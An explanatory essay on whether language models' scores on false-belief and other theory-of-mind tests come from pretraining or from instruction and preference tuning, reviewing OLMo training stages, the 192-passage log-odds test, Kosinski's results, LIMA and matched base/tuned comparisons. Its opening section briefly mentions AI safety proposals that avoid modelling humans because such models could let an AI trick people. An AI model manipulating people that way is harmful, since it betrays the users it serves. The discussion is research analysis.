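# Pretraining and instruction tuning as sources of language models' theory-of-mind scores

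## How models are trained and how their grasp of belief is scored

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict their behaviour. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term in 1978, in a paper on whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, and for decades researchers studied it mostly in children. More recently, they have given the same kinds of tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and the models answer many of the questions correctly. Developers first train these models to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, then train them on far less material to behave as assistants. Researchers still disagree about how much each kind of training contributes to the correct answers.

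The dispute bears on a proposal in AI safety. In "Thoughts on Human Models" (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made a case for trying to build advanced AI that does not model humans. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes one version, "STEM AI", in which a system is confined to science and mathematics. Such a system should be much less able to trick people than one with a detailed model of how people behave. One drawback Hubinger acknowledges is that it would be no use for alignment research, which requires thinking about humans. How hard the plan is depends partly on where models of humans come from. If assistant training produces them, a developer could still pretrain on ordinary text and then omit or redesign the later training. If predicting human text produces them anyway, the developer has to change the text, which is difficult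 because people wrote nearly all of it and much of it is about other people.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. Developers split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network takes a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. If the actual next token had probability p, the loss is −log p, which is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to reduce the loss. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct next token is already in the text.

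The OLMo 2 family is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI released the training data, the code and thousands of checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) along with the finished models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining set of about 3.9 trillion tokens. Over 95% of it comes from the web, and the rest is code, academic papers, mathematics and Wikipedia. The version with 13 billion parameters was pretrained on 5 trillion tokens, so some of the text was used more than once.

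Mid-training keeps the same training signal but changes the data. For OLMo 2, it took 5 to 10% of the base model's training computation, and the size of each adjustment to the model shrank steadily to zero. The developers used academic papers, question-and-answer threads from Stack Exchange, synthetic mathematics problems, the best of the web pages, and FLAN, a collection of 17 billion tokens of tasks phrased as instructions, with their answers. For the successor family, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they deliberately added instruction data and written-out reasoning to prepare for later stages. A model that has just finished mid-training may therefore already have seen a good deal of text that resembles an assistant's work, which is a problem for anyone who wants to treat it as trained purely on web text.

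(The borders of this stage are loose. One survey, *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), gives it a place of its own between pretraining and what follows, whereas *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) counts a closing phase on high-quality data as part of pretraining.)

At this point developers have a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions like it, as an exam paper would.

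All training after pretraining is called post-training, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts paired with good responses, some written by people and some by other models, and train the model to predict the response from the prompt. The loss is still −log p, but the training data is different and is formatted with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins.

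Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. A person, or a model standing in for a person, indicates which response in each pair they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict those preferences, then adjust the language model so that its responses receive higher rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

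Reasoning training rewards a model for correct final answers. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that went into Olmo 3, divides the computation between generating attempts at each problem and computing updates that make the rewarded attempts more likely. In mathematics, a program can assign the reward by comparing the final answer with the known one, without grading the steps in between. The Olmo developers call this technique reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They removed problems that the model already solved too often, since it had little to learn from them.

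Developers vary this order. Olmo 3 comes in an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes out its reasoning first. Both went through the same round of SFT on reasoning examples, which improved the Instruct model's mathematics and code without making its answers longer. They were then trained separately, each with DPO and RLVR. A third version, RL-Zero, had reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO. A model's label therefore doesn't reliably show which training steps it went through.

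A tuned model is one that has had any post-training; developers label such models "instruct", "chat" or "aligned". A matched pair is a base model and a tuned model made from it, such as OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 2 13B Instruct. Both have the same architecture and pretraining, so a difference in their scores must come from post-training or from a test format that suits one of them better. Base training takes much longer than post-training. Ettinger and colleagues gave the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think about 47 days of base training and 9 days of post-training, which included repeated runs to find good settings.

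A matched pair of base and tuned models shows the combined effect of all training after the base model, but not which stage was responsible. The stages also vary by developer. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, point out that the tuned Llama 3 models had SFT and DPO, K2-V2 had only SFT, and OLMo 2 and 3 had SFT, DPO and RLVR. Some well-known models can't be paired. The developers of Qwen 3 32B, for example, never released its base version.

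### The false-belief task and its control

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) uses a scheme from child psychology that divides theory of mind into seven categories: intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, percepts, beliefs and non-literal communication. The beliefs category includes mistaken beliefs about where a thing is, what a container holds and what an object really is, as well as second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about another person's beliefs. Most studies that distinguish base from tuned models test mistaken beliefs about location.

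The standard test for a grasp of belief goes back to a 1983 study by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. In the story, a boy called Maxi and his mother put some chocolate in a blue cupboard. While he is out at the playground, she takes it out, eats a piece and puts the rest in a green cupboard. Children are asked where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes home. None of the three- to four-year-olds correctly pointed to the blue cupboard, against 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds.

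The test works only if Maxi is wrong about where the chocolate is, because then a child who points to the chocolate gives the wrong answer. If Maxi knew it was in the green cupboard, the child could point to it and be right without thinking about Maxi.

False-belief stories also allow a shortcut. A system that always names the first hiding place will get every one right without tracking what the character saw. The true-belief control tells the same story, except that the character is present when the object moves, so the first hiding place is now the wrong answer. A system that always names the original location scores 100% on the false-belief stories and 0% on the controls, while one that always names the current location does the reverse. Both average 50%, the same as random guessing between the two locations. A system can do well on both kinds of story only if its answers change with what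 the character saw. Kouwenhoven and colleagues therefore insist that true-belief scores count as much as false-belief scores. A study that reports only false-belief scores cannot distinguish a system that tracks beliefs from one that favors the first location.

### The 192 passages

Much of the evidence on base and tuned models comes from one set of stories. In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote 12 scenarios in which one character puts an object in a start location and a second character moves it to an end location. In one scenario, David and Marta buy wine for a party, with the garage as the start location and the fridge as the end location. Each scenario has 16 versions because four features of the text each take two values.

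| Feature | One value | The other value |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge state | False belief: David is out when Marta moves the wine | True belief: David watches her move it |
| Cue | Explicit: "David thinks the wine is in the" | Implicit: "David goes to get the wine from the" |
| Location mentioned first | Garage | Fridge |
| Location mentioned last | Fridge | Garage |

Two values for each of four features make 16 versions, and 12 scenarios make 192 passages.

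In the false-belief version, David gets home, stores the wine in the garage and takes a drink from the fridge. He then goes out for snacks. Marta decides the wine should be cold and moves it from the garage to the fridge. David comes back wanting to put the wine out, and the passage stops just before the word for where he thinks it is or where he goes to get it. The right word is "garage". In the true-belief version, David watches Marta move the wine before he goes out, and the right word is "fridge".

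The drink is included so that the passage names the fridge and the garage twice each, which prevents a model from succeeding by favouring the more frequent word. Swapping the order of mention (David takes his drink before he stores the wine, say, or Marta moves the wine "into the fridge from the garage") controls for a tendency to favour whichever place came first or last. David leaves the house in both versions, so his leaving is no clue by itself. Some surface clues remain. In the published examples, the character "watches" the move in the true-belief version and never in the false-belief one, and a model could use that word to answer correctly without representing anybody's belief.

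Trott and colleagues wrote the stories from scratch so that they could not be in the training data of the model being tested. The stories have been public for years, so newer models might have been trained on them. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched for them in the training data of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. They found links to the project's web pages in the index of a large web archive, but the archived pages did not contain the stories. They also searched for the exact text in the parts of the post-training data most likely to contain it and found no matches.

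The set is small. Each combination of knowledge state and cue has 48 passages, so one passage is worth about two percentage points, and the 48 are variations on the same 12 plots. A score of 100% is also not the natural benchmark, because the adults Trott and colleagues kept after attention checks chose the right location 82.7% of the time.

In the original study, Trott and colleagues wanted to find out how far exposure to language alone could produce sensitivity to belief. They left out models trained with RLHF because human feedback is arguably a different kind of signal from the statistics of text. But OpenAI had already trained their main model, a version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-002, further to follow instructions. Its score on the passages therefore reflected both pretraining and instruction tuning, whose effects a matched pair of models is meant to separate.

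### Scoring by log-odds

Nobody has to ask the model anything in order to score these passages. The experimenter feeds in the unfinished text and reads off the probabilities that the model gives to the two locations as the next word. The measure is the log-odds:

log2( p(start) / p(end) )

The log-odds are positive when the start location is more probable, negative when the end location is, and zero when the two are equally probable. A value of 1 means the start location is twice as probable as the end location, 2 means four times, and −3 means the end location is eight times as probable. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) count a false-belief passage as correct when the log-odds are above zero, and a true-belief passage as correct when they are zero or below. Accuracy is the share of passages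 counted as correct.

An example with invented probabilities shows how the wine story with the "thinks" ending is scored. If a model gives "garage" 0.40 and "fridge" 0.10 on the false-belief version, the log-odds are log2(0.40 / 0.10) = log2(4) = 2. This is above zero, so the passage counts as correct. If the same model gives "garage" 0.30 and "fridge" 0.15 on the true-belief version, the log-odds are log2(0.30 / 0.15) = log2(2) = 1. This is also above zero, but the passage counts as wrong because David saw the wine go into the fridge.

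The invented model did respond to what David saw, though. Its log-odds fell from 2 to 1, which is the right direction but not far enough to change its answer, so accuracy doesn't capture the shift. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, therefore report a second measure, sensitivity. They fit a statistical model to a language model's log-odds on all 192 passages, with and without the character's knowledge state as a predictor, and test whether including it improves the fit. A language model can be sensitive and still have an accuracy near 50% if a strong bias towards one location outweighs the effect of what the character saw. When two studies seem to disagree about whether a model "passes", they may have used different measures.

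Log-odds also leave out every other word. In the example, half or more of the probability went elsewhere, perhaps to "kitchen" or "cellar", and a model that gave the two locations 0.002 and 0.001 would get the same score as one that gave them 0.30 and 0.15. This made little difference in the 2022 study, where accuracy was 74.5% by log-odds and 73.4% when the experimenters took the model's single most probable word instead. Words that span several tokens pose a smaller problem. Researchers usually add up the log probabilities of the pieces, but "basket" can also be the beginning of "basketball", so Kouwenhoven and colleagues apply a correction that leaves only the probability of the complete word.

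### Completing a sentence or answering a question

Alternatively, experimenters can question a tuned model directly by putting the passage in its chat template, followed by "Where does David think the wine is?" They can then grade whatever it writes, or begin the reply for it ("David thinks the wine is in the") and compare the probabilities of "garage" and "fridge" as before.

The test format can favor either a base model or its instruction-tuned version. Text completion favors the base model because pretraining rewards continuing text, and Sarıtaş and colleagues note that researchers often use this format for base models. The tuned model was trained more recently on queries inside a template, so a passage that stops mid-sentence is unlike most of its recent training data. Questions favor the tuned model. A base model may fail a question by producing something other than an answer, which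 is little evidence of whether it tracked what a character saw.

In their main comparison, Trott, Taylor and colleagues gave base and tuned models the same unfinished passages to keep the wording constant, but they acknowledged that this could be unfair to the tuned models. They therefore retested 21 tuned models with questions in each model's own template. Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models did not improve. This is some evidence that completion scores do not greatly understate tuned models' performance, at least on these short stories and for tuned models of this kind.

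Log-odds scoring is less suited to models with reasoning training. It takes the answer from the very next word, whereas a reasoning model normally writes at some length before answering, so the method tests the model without its main advantage. The method also requires access to the model's word probabilities. Anyone can get these from a model whose parameters are public, but many commercial services withhold them, and few companies release the base versions of their best models. The matched-pair evidence therefore comes largely from open models.

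## The view that predicting text produces the ability and later training only draws it out

One view attributes the scores almost entirely to pretraining. People write text, much of it about people, so a system that learns to predict text well also develops a working model of what people believe and want. Post-training then gets the system to use that model to answer questions.

### From predicting text to modelling minds

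Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, sets out the argument in detail. He starts from a standard picture of agency: an agent has beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be, forms intentions on the basis of both, and acts on them. Writing is one such act. The training data contain only the words, but the words depend on the state of mind of whoever wrote them. It follows that

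p(next word | text so far) = Σ p(next word | state, text so far) × p(state | text so far)

where the sum runs over the states of mind the writer might be in. The second factor is an inference about the writer from the text so far, and the first is a prediction of what a writer in that state would put next. Andreas gives the example of a passage that begins by citing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Presumably almost nobody believes this, so the training data will contain few such passages to copy. To continue plausibly, a predictor needs some idea of what else a person with that belief would think.

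Inferring a writer's opinion can lower a predictor's loss. Suppose half the contributors to a website think a certain diet works and half think it fails, and each group states its own opinion 90% of the time. A predictor that ignores who is writing can do no better than give "works" and "fails" a probability of 0.5 each, for a loss of −log2(0.5) = 1 bit. A predictor that infers the writer's opinion from earlier sentences gives the likelier word a probability of 0.9, for an average loss of about 0.47 bits. Because training reduces loss, it favours the second predictor.

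A model that always predicts that characters will look for an object where it really is will be wrong when a character has a false belief about its location. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) points out that human language is full of descriptions of mental states and of protagonists who disagree about the facts, so a model trained on it would benefit greatly from theory of mind. In an interview for PsyPost's *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability* (2025), he went further and said that a model "must" represent the psychological processes behind a sentence to predict its next word.

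The "must" doesn't follow, because the formula describes the ideal prediction, and a network can approximate that prediction without computing the terms on the right-hand side. Any surface pattern that yields the same probabilities reduces the loss by the same amount. How strongly training favors learning the inference also depends on how often it matters. If tracking a mistaken belief saves one bit on one token in a million, it lowers the average loss by a millionth of a bit, and a network with limited capacity can lower its loss more by learning more common patterns. This is why the argument is usually about large models. Andreas makes a weaker claim than Kosinski, that current models sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these affect what the models write. He also warns that systems often settle on the wrong hidden variables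 when they have to discover them without labels.

Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article consisted of ten statements by a single author, with no label showing the author's type. Andreas trained a small network to predict the text of 10,000 articles. After the network had processed five statements, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal activity with 98% accuracy. When he set that activity to its average for the first type of author, 89% of the statements the network then generated belonged to that type's set.

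Something similar happened with real text in a 2017 experiment that Andreas recounts. Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit came to track whether a review was favourable, and it matched the ratings (reduced to good or bad) 92% of the time. Fixing that unit at a high value made the network write praise, and fixing it at a low value made it write complaints.

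Neither network had any post-training, so prediction alone produced a record of the writer's attitude that the network then used. This supports a modest version of the view. Neither experiment tested whether a network can keep a character's belief separate from what the narrator says is true, as a false-belief story requires. Andreas gives a closer example, a passage in which Syd eats a colleague's lunch and refills her lunchbox from the vending machine so that she won't notice. But OpenAI had already tuned text-davinci-002, the model that wrote the passage.

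### What exposure to language does for children

Developmental psychologists have a related hypothesis that children learn to reason about beliefs partly by hearing language about them. Verbs such as "know" and "believe" may help, and so may taking part in conversation. Researchers have paid particular attention to complement clauses, as in "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies". That sentence can be true even if Fred stayed at home, so a child who masters the construction has a way to express a false belief.

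Hale and Tager-Flusberg tested this in 2003 with English-speaking children aged between three years and four years ten months. They measured the children's false-belief reasoning before and after training them in three groups. One group practised complement clauses, another practised false-belief tasks, and the third practised relative clauses, which also place one clause inside another but don't attribute a thought to anyone. The first two groups improved significantly, but the third did not.

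*Do complement clauses with first- or third-person perspective support false-belief reasoning?*, by Thomsen, Kandemirci and colleagues, describes serious flaws in this study that weaken its apparent evidence that the grammar of belief reports matters. The final test included questions such as "What did you think was in the box when you first saw it?", which contains a complement clause, so the training might have helped children understand the question without changing their grasp of belief. The complement group also heard only two genuine complement clauses, because most of the training sentences used direct speech ("The boy says, 'I kissed Grover'").

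Thomsen and colleagues ran a better-controlled study with 76 three-year-olds, who all did the same activities about mistakes and disagreements over eight sessions in four weeks. During the activities, one group heard simple clauses, another heard first-person complements ("I thought that...") and the third heard third-person complements ("She thought that..."). The false-belief tests contained no complement clauses. The first-person group improved significantly more than the simple-clause group. The third-person group did not, although the two complement groups did not differ significantly from each other.

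Complement clauses are probably not the only kind of language that helps children understand false beliefs. In *The role of language in the development of false belief understanding* (2003), three-year-olds also improved after talk that shifted between perspectives on deceptive objects without using any mental-state terms. Seeing the objects without language did not help.

This evidence supports a causal role for language, but every child in these studies also had parents, playmates and several years of watching people act on what they know. The experiments show that language adds something to that experience, but they can't show that language alone, which is all a language model gets in pretraining, would be enough.

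### GPT-3 against a human baseline

Language models can be used to test whether exposure to language is enough to explain sensitivity to false belief. GPT-3 scored 74.5% on the 192 passages, well above chance but below the human 82.7%. Trott and colleagues then tested whether GPT-3's log-odds could account for the human answers. Adding what the character knew still improved their predictions of those answers, so people were responding to something about the character's knowledge that GPT-3's probabilities did not capture. They concluded that exposure to language can in principle explain some sensitivity to false belief, but not all of it.

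The eight-point human lead over GPT-3 depends on excluding the 513 of 1,156 participants who failed at least one attention check. With no exclusions, human accuracy was 55.8%. Excluding only the answers that named neither location raised it to 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3. Trott and colleagues argue that excluding everyone who failed a check gives a better estimate for attentive adults, which seems right because most of the failed checks involved answers that named neither location.

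GPT-3 leaned towards the original location when the passage ended with "thinks" and towards the current one when it ended with the character going to get the object. This fits the language-exposure hypothesis especially well, because a model could learn the difference from the statistics of ordinary text. Writers have little reason to say that someone "thinks" the wine is in the garage if everybody knows it is there, so the verb can signal a mistake. Trott, Taylor and colleagues later found the same bias in people.

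The comparison favors the model even as a test of what language alone can teach, because GPT-3 was trained on more than 200 billion words, about 2,000 times as many as a ten-year-old has heard.

### Kosinski's scores

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (March 2023), Kosinski tested successive OpenAI models on 40 false-belief tasks. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40%, the second 70%, GPT-3.5 90% and GPT-4 95%. He compared these scores with those of children aged from three and a half to seven, and suggested that the ability had arisen as a by-product of the models' improving language skills.

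The original tasks lacked true-belief controls, which Kosinski added after reviewers and other researchers criticised the design. The final version is much harder. In one task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside. The model completes one sentence about what is in the bag and another about what Sam tells a friend she has found. In three control stories, Sam looks inside first, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. Kosinski then swapped the popcorn and chocolate in all four stories, making eight stories with two sentences each. He counted a task as solved only if the model got all sixteen sentences right.

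That rule makes guessing almost useless, but it also makes the percentages hard to compare with ordinary accuracy. A model that got each sentence right 95% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would solve only 44% of the tasks (0.95^16). The children in the comparison did not have to meet such a strict standard.

GPT-3.5's score (Kosinski calls the model GPT-3-davinci-003) fell from 90% to 60% when he revised the stories and to 20% when he added the controls. GPT-4's score fell from 95% to 75%. Much of GPT-3.5's original success therefore didn't depend on tracking what the character knew, whereas GPT-4 could usually adjust its answer when the character had the right information. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), still called the by-product hypothesis an "intriguing possibility".

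### Which of the models OpenAI had already tuned

Kosinski treated his results as evidence about learning from language, as did Trott and colleagues. How well the results support that reading depends on what else OpenAI had done to the models besides training them to predict text.

OpenAI's old model names are easy to confuse. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* lists ada, babbage, curie and davinci as the base GPT-3 models, separately from the models whose names begin with "text-". *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong post whose comments quote OpenAI's model index, gives the training methods for two of the "text-" models. OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on human-written responses and on model outputs that human raters had given 7 out of 7, and it trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes the same difference.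 (davinci-002, without the "text-", is a different model, a base model that OpenAI released later.) OpenAI also used RLHF to train ChatGPT, according to its statement in AIwire (2022), and the released GPT-4, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

| Model | Tuning | Kosinski's March 2023 score | Kosinski's final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | Supervised fine-tuning | 70% | 5% |
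| text-davinci-003 | RLHF | 90% | 20% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) | RLHF | Not reported | 20% |
| GPT-4 | RLHF | 95% | 75% |

Every high-scoring model in Kosinski's results was tuned, so the results are compatible with the ability coming from pretraining, tuning or both. His phrase "improving language skills" covers all three possibilities. The rise in scores from one model to the next doesn't show which is right, because OpenAI changed the tuning along the way and may have changed the pretraining too. It is also unclear which model the weakest GPT-3 in the March version was. The label "davinci-001" fits text-davinci-001, a tuned model, but the date Kosinski gives, May 2020, is when OpenAI announced the base model.

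Using text-davinci-002 also weakens Trott and colleagues' attempt to exclude human feedback from their test. The model was not trained with RLHF, but it was trained on outputs that people had selected. An OpenAI researcher quoted in the LessWrong post said those outputs came mostly from previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models.

Trott and colleagues tested base models in an exploratory analysis and found that davinci chose the right location on 60.4% of passages, compared with 73.4% for text-davinci-002. Tuning may not explain the whole 13-point gap, because the two models may also differ in pretraining. Trott and colleagues describe text-davinci-002 as davinci with extra fine-tuning, but Kosinski dates it to January 2022, 20 months after the first GPT-3, and OpenAI could have changed the pretraining in between. The safest reading is that pretraining gave davinci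 some ability on these stories, and that tuning, different pretraining or both gave text-davinci-002 more.

### Whether tuning teaches mainly format

People who credit pretraining can accept all this. They think tuning teaches a model how to respond, which lets it show more of the ability it already had, so they expect tuned models to score higher.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave this idea its best-known form, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that in alignment (their word for tuning it into an assistant) it learns which formats to use with users. They reasoned that if tuning adds so little, a small amount should be enough, so they fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts and responses (about 750,000 tokens), with no preference training.

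The researchers then had people compare LIMA's responses to 300 new prompts with those of other models. LIMA's response was as good or better in 65% of comparisons with text-davinci-003 and 43% with GPT-4. It also beat a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. When the researchers checked 50 responses themselves, 44 met the requirements of the prompt. It seems much more likely that a thousand examples taught the model to write like an assistant than that they taught it everything it needed for these results.

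Exam results for GPT-4 also support this view. Its base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of OpenAI's exam set, and the RLHF version averaged 74.0%. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that the base model did 3 to 5% better on medical questions than the released one. Scores on some individual exams changed more than the average. With RLHF, GPT-4's score rose by 10 points on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination and fell by about 5 on SAT mathematics. Single exams are short, so some of this is probably noise. The near-zero average effect on exams is still weak evidence about the effect on false-belief stories, and Kosinski tested only the released GPT-4.

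LIMA has a similar limitation. Zhou and colleagues measured which responses people preferred, and people may prefer a response for its manner, which is what tuning teaches under the hypothesis. They didn't test whether the tuned model reasoned about beliefs better than its base version.

Results from a small amount of tuning also don't establish what the much larger amount given to commercial models does. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) makes this objection to the studies behind the hypothesis, which show that superficial methods can align a model to some degree but not how much of ordinary alignment is superficial. Even if a thousand examples are enough to make a model a decent assistant, a million examples and a round of reinforcement learning may teach it something new.

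*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) criticises the hypothesis for not precisely defining terms such as "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats". Supporters cite different kinds of evidence for it: the small number of examples needed, the small number of parameters changed, or the success of prompting without training. The paper proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of a result by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

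The distinction between producing an ability and drawing it out is vague, which matters for interpreting false-belief scores. A base model's probabilities can depend on what a character saw, yet the model can still score 50% because a strong bias makes it favour the first location every time. If tuning removed only that bias, the score could rise to nearly 100%. One person could say that tuning gave the model the ability to pass the test, and another that it uncovered an existing ability, while both agreed about everything that had happened inside the model.

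*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) gives a clearer case of later training adding something. It applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from early in pretraining and measured success on mathematics problems by pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right, and pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts is right. Both rose, whereas pass@32 would have stayed about the same if the training had only made the model more likely to give answers it could already find. The models that did better before reinforcement learning generally did better after it, so the result still depended heavily on pretraining. The problems were mathematical and the base models unfinished, and a fully pretrained model may have less left to learn. But the result rules out a general principle that post-training can only draw out abilities that pretraining produced.

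## The view that training on instructions and dialogue adds something pretraining lacks

On a second view, pretraining leaves something out because a model's loss depends only on predicting the next token, whether or not the continuation would help anybody. Instruction tuning and preference training favour responses that suit the person who asked, and a model might learn from them to take other people's perspectives into account. Van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023) suggested this in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* after comparing base and tuned models with schoolchildren.

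### Eleven models and 73 children

Van Duijn and colleagues tested four base models: Falcon 7B, LLaMA 30B, BLOOM and davinci, the original GPT-3. The seven tuned models were Falcon 7B Instruct, Flan-T5, text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-turbo, PaLM 2, PaLM 2-chat and GPT-4. The children came from two schools in the Netherlands. Thirty-seven of them, aged seven or eight, took the Sally-Anne and Strange Stories tests, and 36 aged nine or ten took the Imposing Memory test.

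In Sally-Anne, a false-belief task like the story of Maxi's chocolate, Anne moves Sally's ball from a box to a basket while Sally is away. Participants say where Sally will look for the ball, and then why. A harder version tests second-order belief. An ice-cream man tells Sally that he is moving from the fountain to the swings and then, without Sally knowing, tells Anne too. When Sally hears that Anne has gone to buy ice cream, she should think Anne went to the fountain.

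The seven Strange Stories include a lie, a practical joke, a sarcastic remark and a double bluff. In one, a girl who wanted a rabbit for Christmas unwraps a pile of books and says she is really happy with them. Participants say whether what she said is true and why she said it.

Imposing Memory consists of two longer stories followed by true-or-false statements. Ten of these are about mental states nested up to five deep (for example, that Helen thought Sam didn't believe she knew where the stamp shop was). Twelve others only require the participant to remember facts.

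Models could have memorised the Sally-Anne and Strange Stories tests, which are old and widely published. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore used three versions of each: the original, a copy with different names and objects, and a new story about the same phenomenon. They had never published their version of Imposing Memory, so they left it unchanged. On the first two tests, a correct answer earned one point and a good explanation up to two more, as judged by two expert raters.

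No base model's average score across all the tests reached the children's level. The only models that came close to that level or passed it were larger tuned ones, and GPT-4 did best.

The results on individual tests are less one-sided. Three of the four base models outscored the children on first-order Sally-Anne, but the children averaged only 0.45 out of 1 on that test and 0.225 on the second-order version. Their scores were probably low because they had to read from a screen, type their answers and explain them. Among the tuned models, only GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 outscored the children on second-order belief, and both scored well below them on the completely new story.

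On the Strange Stories, the base models did worse than the children on most items and better on the hardest ones, where the children's scores dropped. Several large tuned models matched or beat the children throughout, and rewriting the stories hardly affected their scores. On Imposing Memory, all the base models and almost all the tuned ones did worse than the children. Only GPT-4 did well at every level of nesting. Much of the tuned models' overall lead therefore comes from the Strange Stories and from GPT-4.

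### Tuning as a reward for cooperation

Van Duijn and colleagues explained the lead by comparing instruction tuning with how people grow up. Human communication requires speakers and listeners to be willing to coordinate their thinking. When a child does this, other people reward the child by understanding and responding, and they may exclude a child who doesn't. Instruction tuning rewards similar behaviour in a model, so it may strengthen the model's capacity to coordinate with another person's perspective. Theory-of-mind tests draw on that capacity.

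Van Duijn and colleagues accept that models probably learn most of their abilities in pretraining, and they describe tuning as teaching a model to apply its knowledge appropriately. They also point out that books and online forums are full of irony, jokes and misunderstandings, which should have prepared base models for the Strange Stories too. They suggest that the base models may have the knowledge but that it "does not surface due to the test format". If so, the children's lead over the base models could be due to the test format rather than to anything the base models lacked.

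Their results are weak evidence about tuning because the two groups of models differed in many other ways. The tuned group included GPT-4, which was probably the largest model and came from a developer with only one model in the base group. Falcon 7B and Falcon 7B Instruct are the only clearly matched pair. Davinci and text-davinci-003 look like another, but OpenAI may have changed the pretraining between them. The Falcon pair does not favour the hypothesis, because Falcon 7B was the exception to the general collapse on the new second-order story, while Falcon 7B Instruct failed every second-order question. Both have only 7 billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to what tuning does for a large model.

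The prompts also differed. Tuned models got questions much like the children's. Base models got unfinished sentences ("Sally will look for the ball in the") on Sally-Anne and the Strange Stories, and two worked examples on Imposing Memory. When van Duijn and colleagues asked a tuned model why Sally would look there, they included the answer it had just given, right or wrong. The base models' own answers were often too garbled to include, so the researchers inserted the correct one, which meant a base model could earn explanation marks for a question it had got wrong.

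These differences don't all favour the tuned models. Text-davinci-003 scored consistently low on Sally-Anne, although Kosinski had reported high scores for it earlier that year. Van Duijn and colleagues attributed the gap to format, because Kosinski had asked the model to complete sentences and they had asked it open questions. *ToMChallenges* (2023) tested three OpenAI models on the same stories in six formats and found that text completion gave the best results overall. The base models may therefore have had the easier format on two of the three tests and still scored lower overall, which somewhat supports the hypothesis.

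If the hypothesis is right, tuning that rewards cooperation more should improve scores more, and the improvement should be greater for questions about people than for other questions of the same form. A tuned model should also outscore its own base model on the same test. Kouwenhoven and colleagues, including van Duijn, later tested the hypothesis by making this comparison with 17 models.

### PaLM before and after instruction tuning

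Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) compared a matched pair of much larger models at Google in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. The pair was PaLM, a base model with 540 billion parameters, and Flan-PaLM, which Google made by fine-tuning PaLM. The researchers also tested three other models and a large sample of British adults.

They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with three to five characters, and 20 true-or-false statements about each story. Half the statements are about what characters think, feel or want. The other half are about facts in the story and have roughly equally complex wording, so they test whether a model can follow the story and answer this kind of question at all.

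Street and colleagues number the statements from second to sixth order, counting the reader's own state of mind as the first. A statement about what one character believes is therefore second-order, and a statement about what one character believes another believes is third-order. The second-order Sally-Anne question would be third-order in this numbering.

To score an answer, they added up the probabilities the model assigned to "True", "true" and "TRUE" and compared the total with the total for the same forms of "false". They tested each statement with four prompts, using two wordings and putting either "true" or "false" first in each. This produced 280 answers about mental states and 280 about facts for each model.

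| Statements | PaLM (% correct) | Flan-PaLM (% correct) | Adults (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 64 | 100 | 96 |
| Third-order | 55 | 95 | 93 |
| Fourth-order | 59 | 79 | 82 |
| Fifth-order | 61 | 77 | 98 |
| Sixth-order | 57 | 71 | 82 |
| All mental states | 59 | 84 | 90 |
| Facts | 60 | 94 | 98 |

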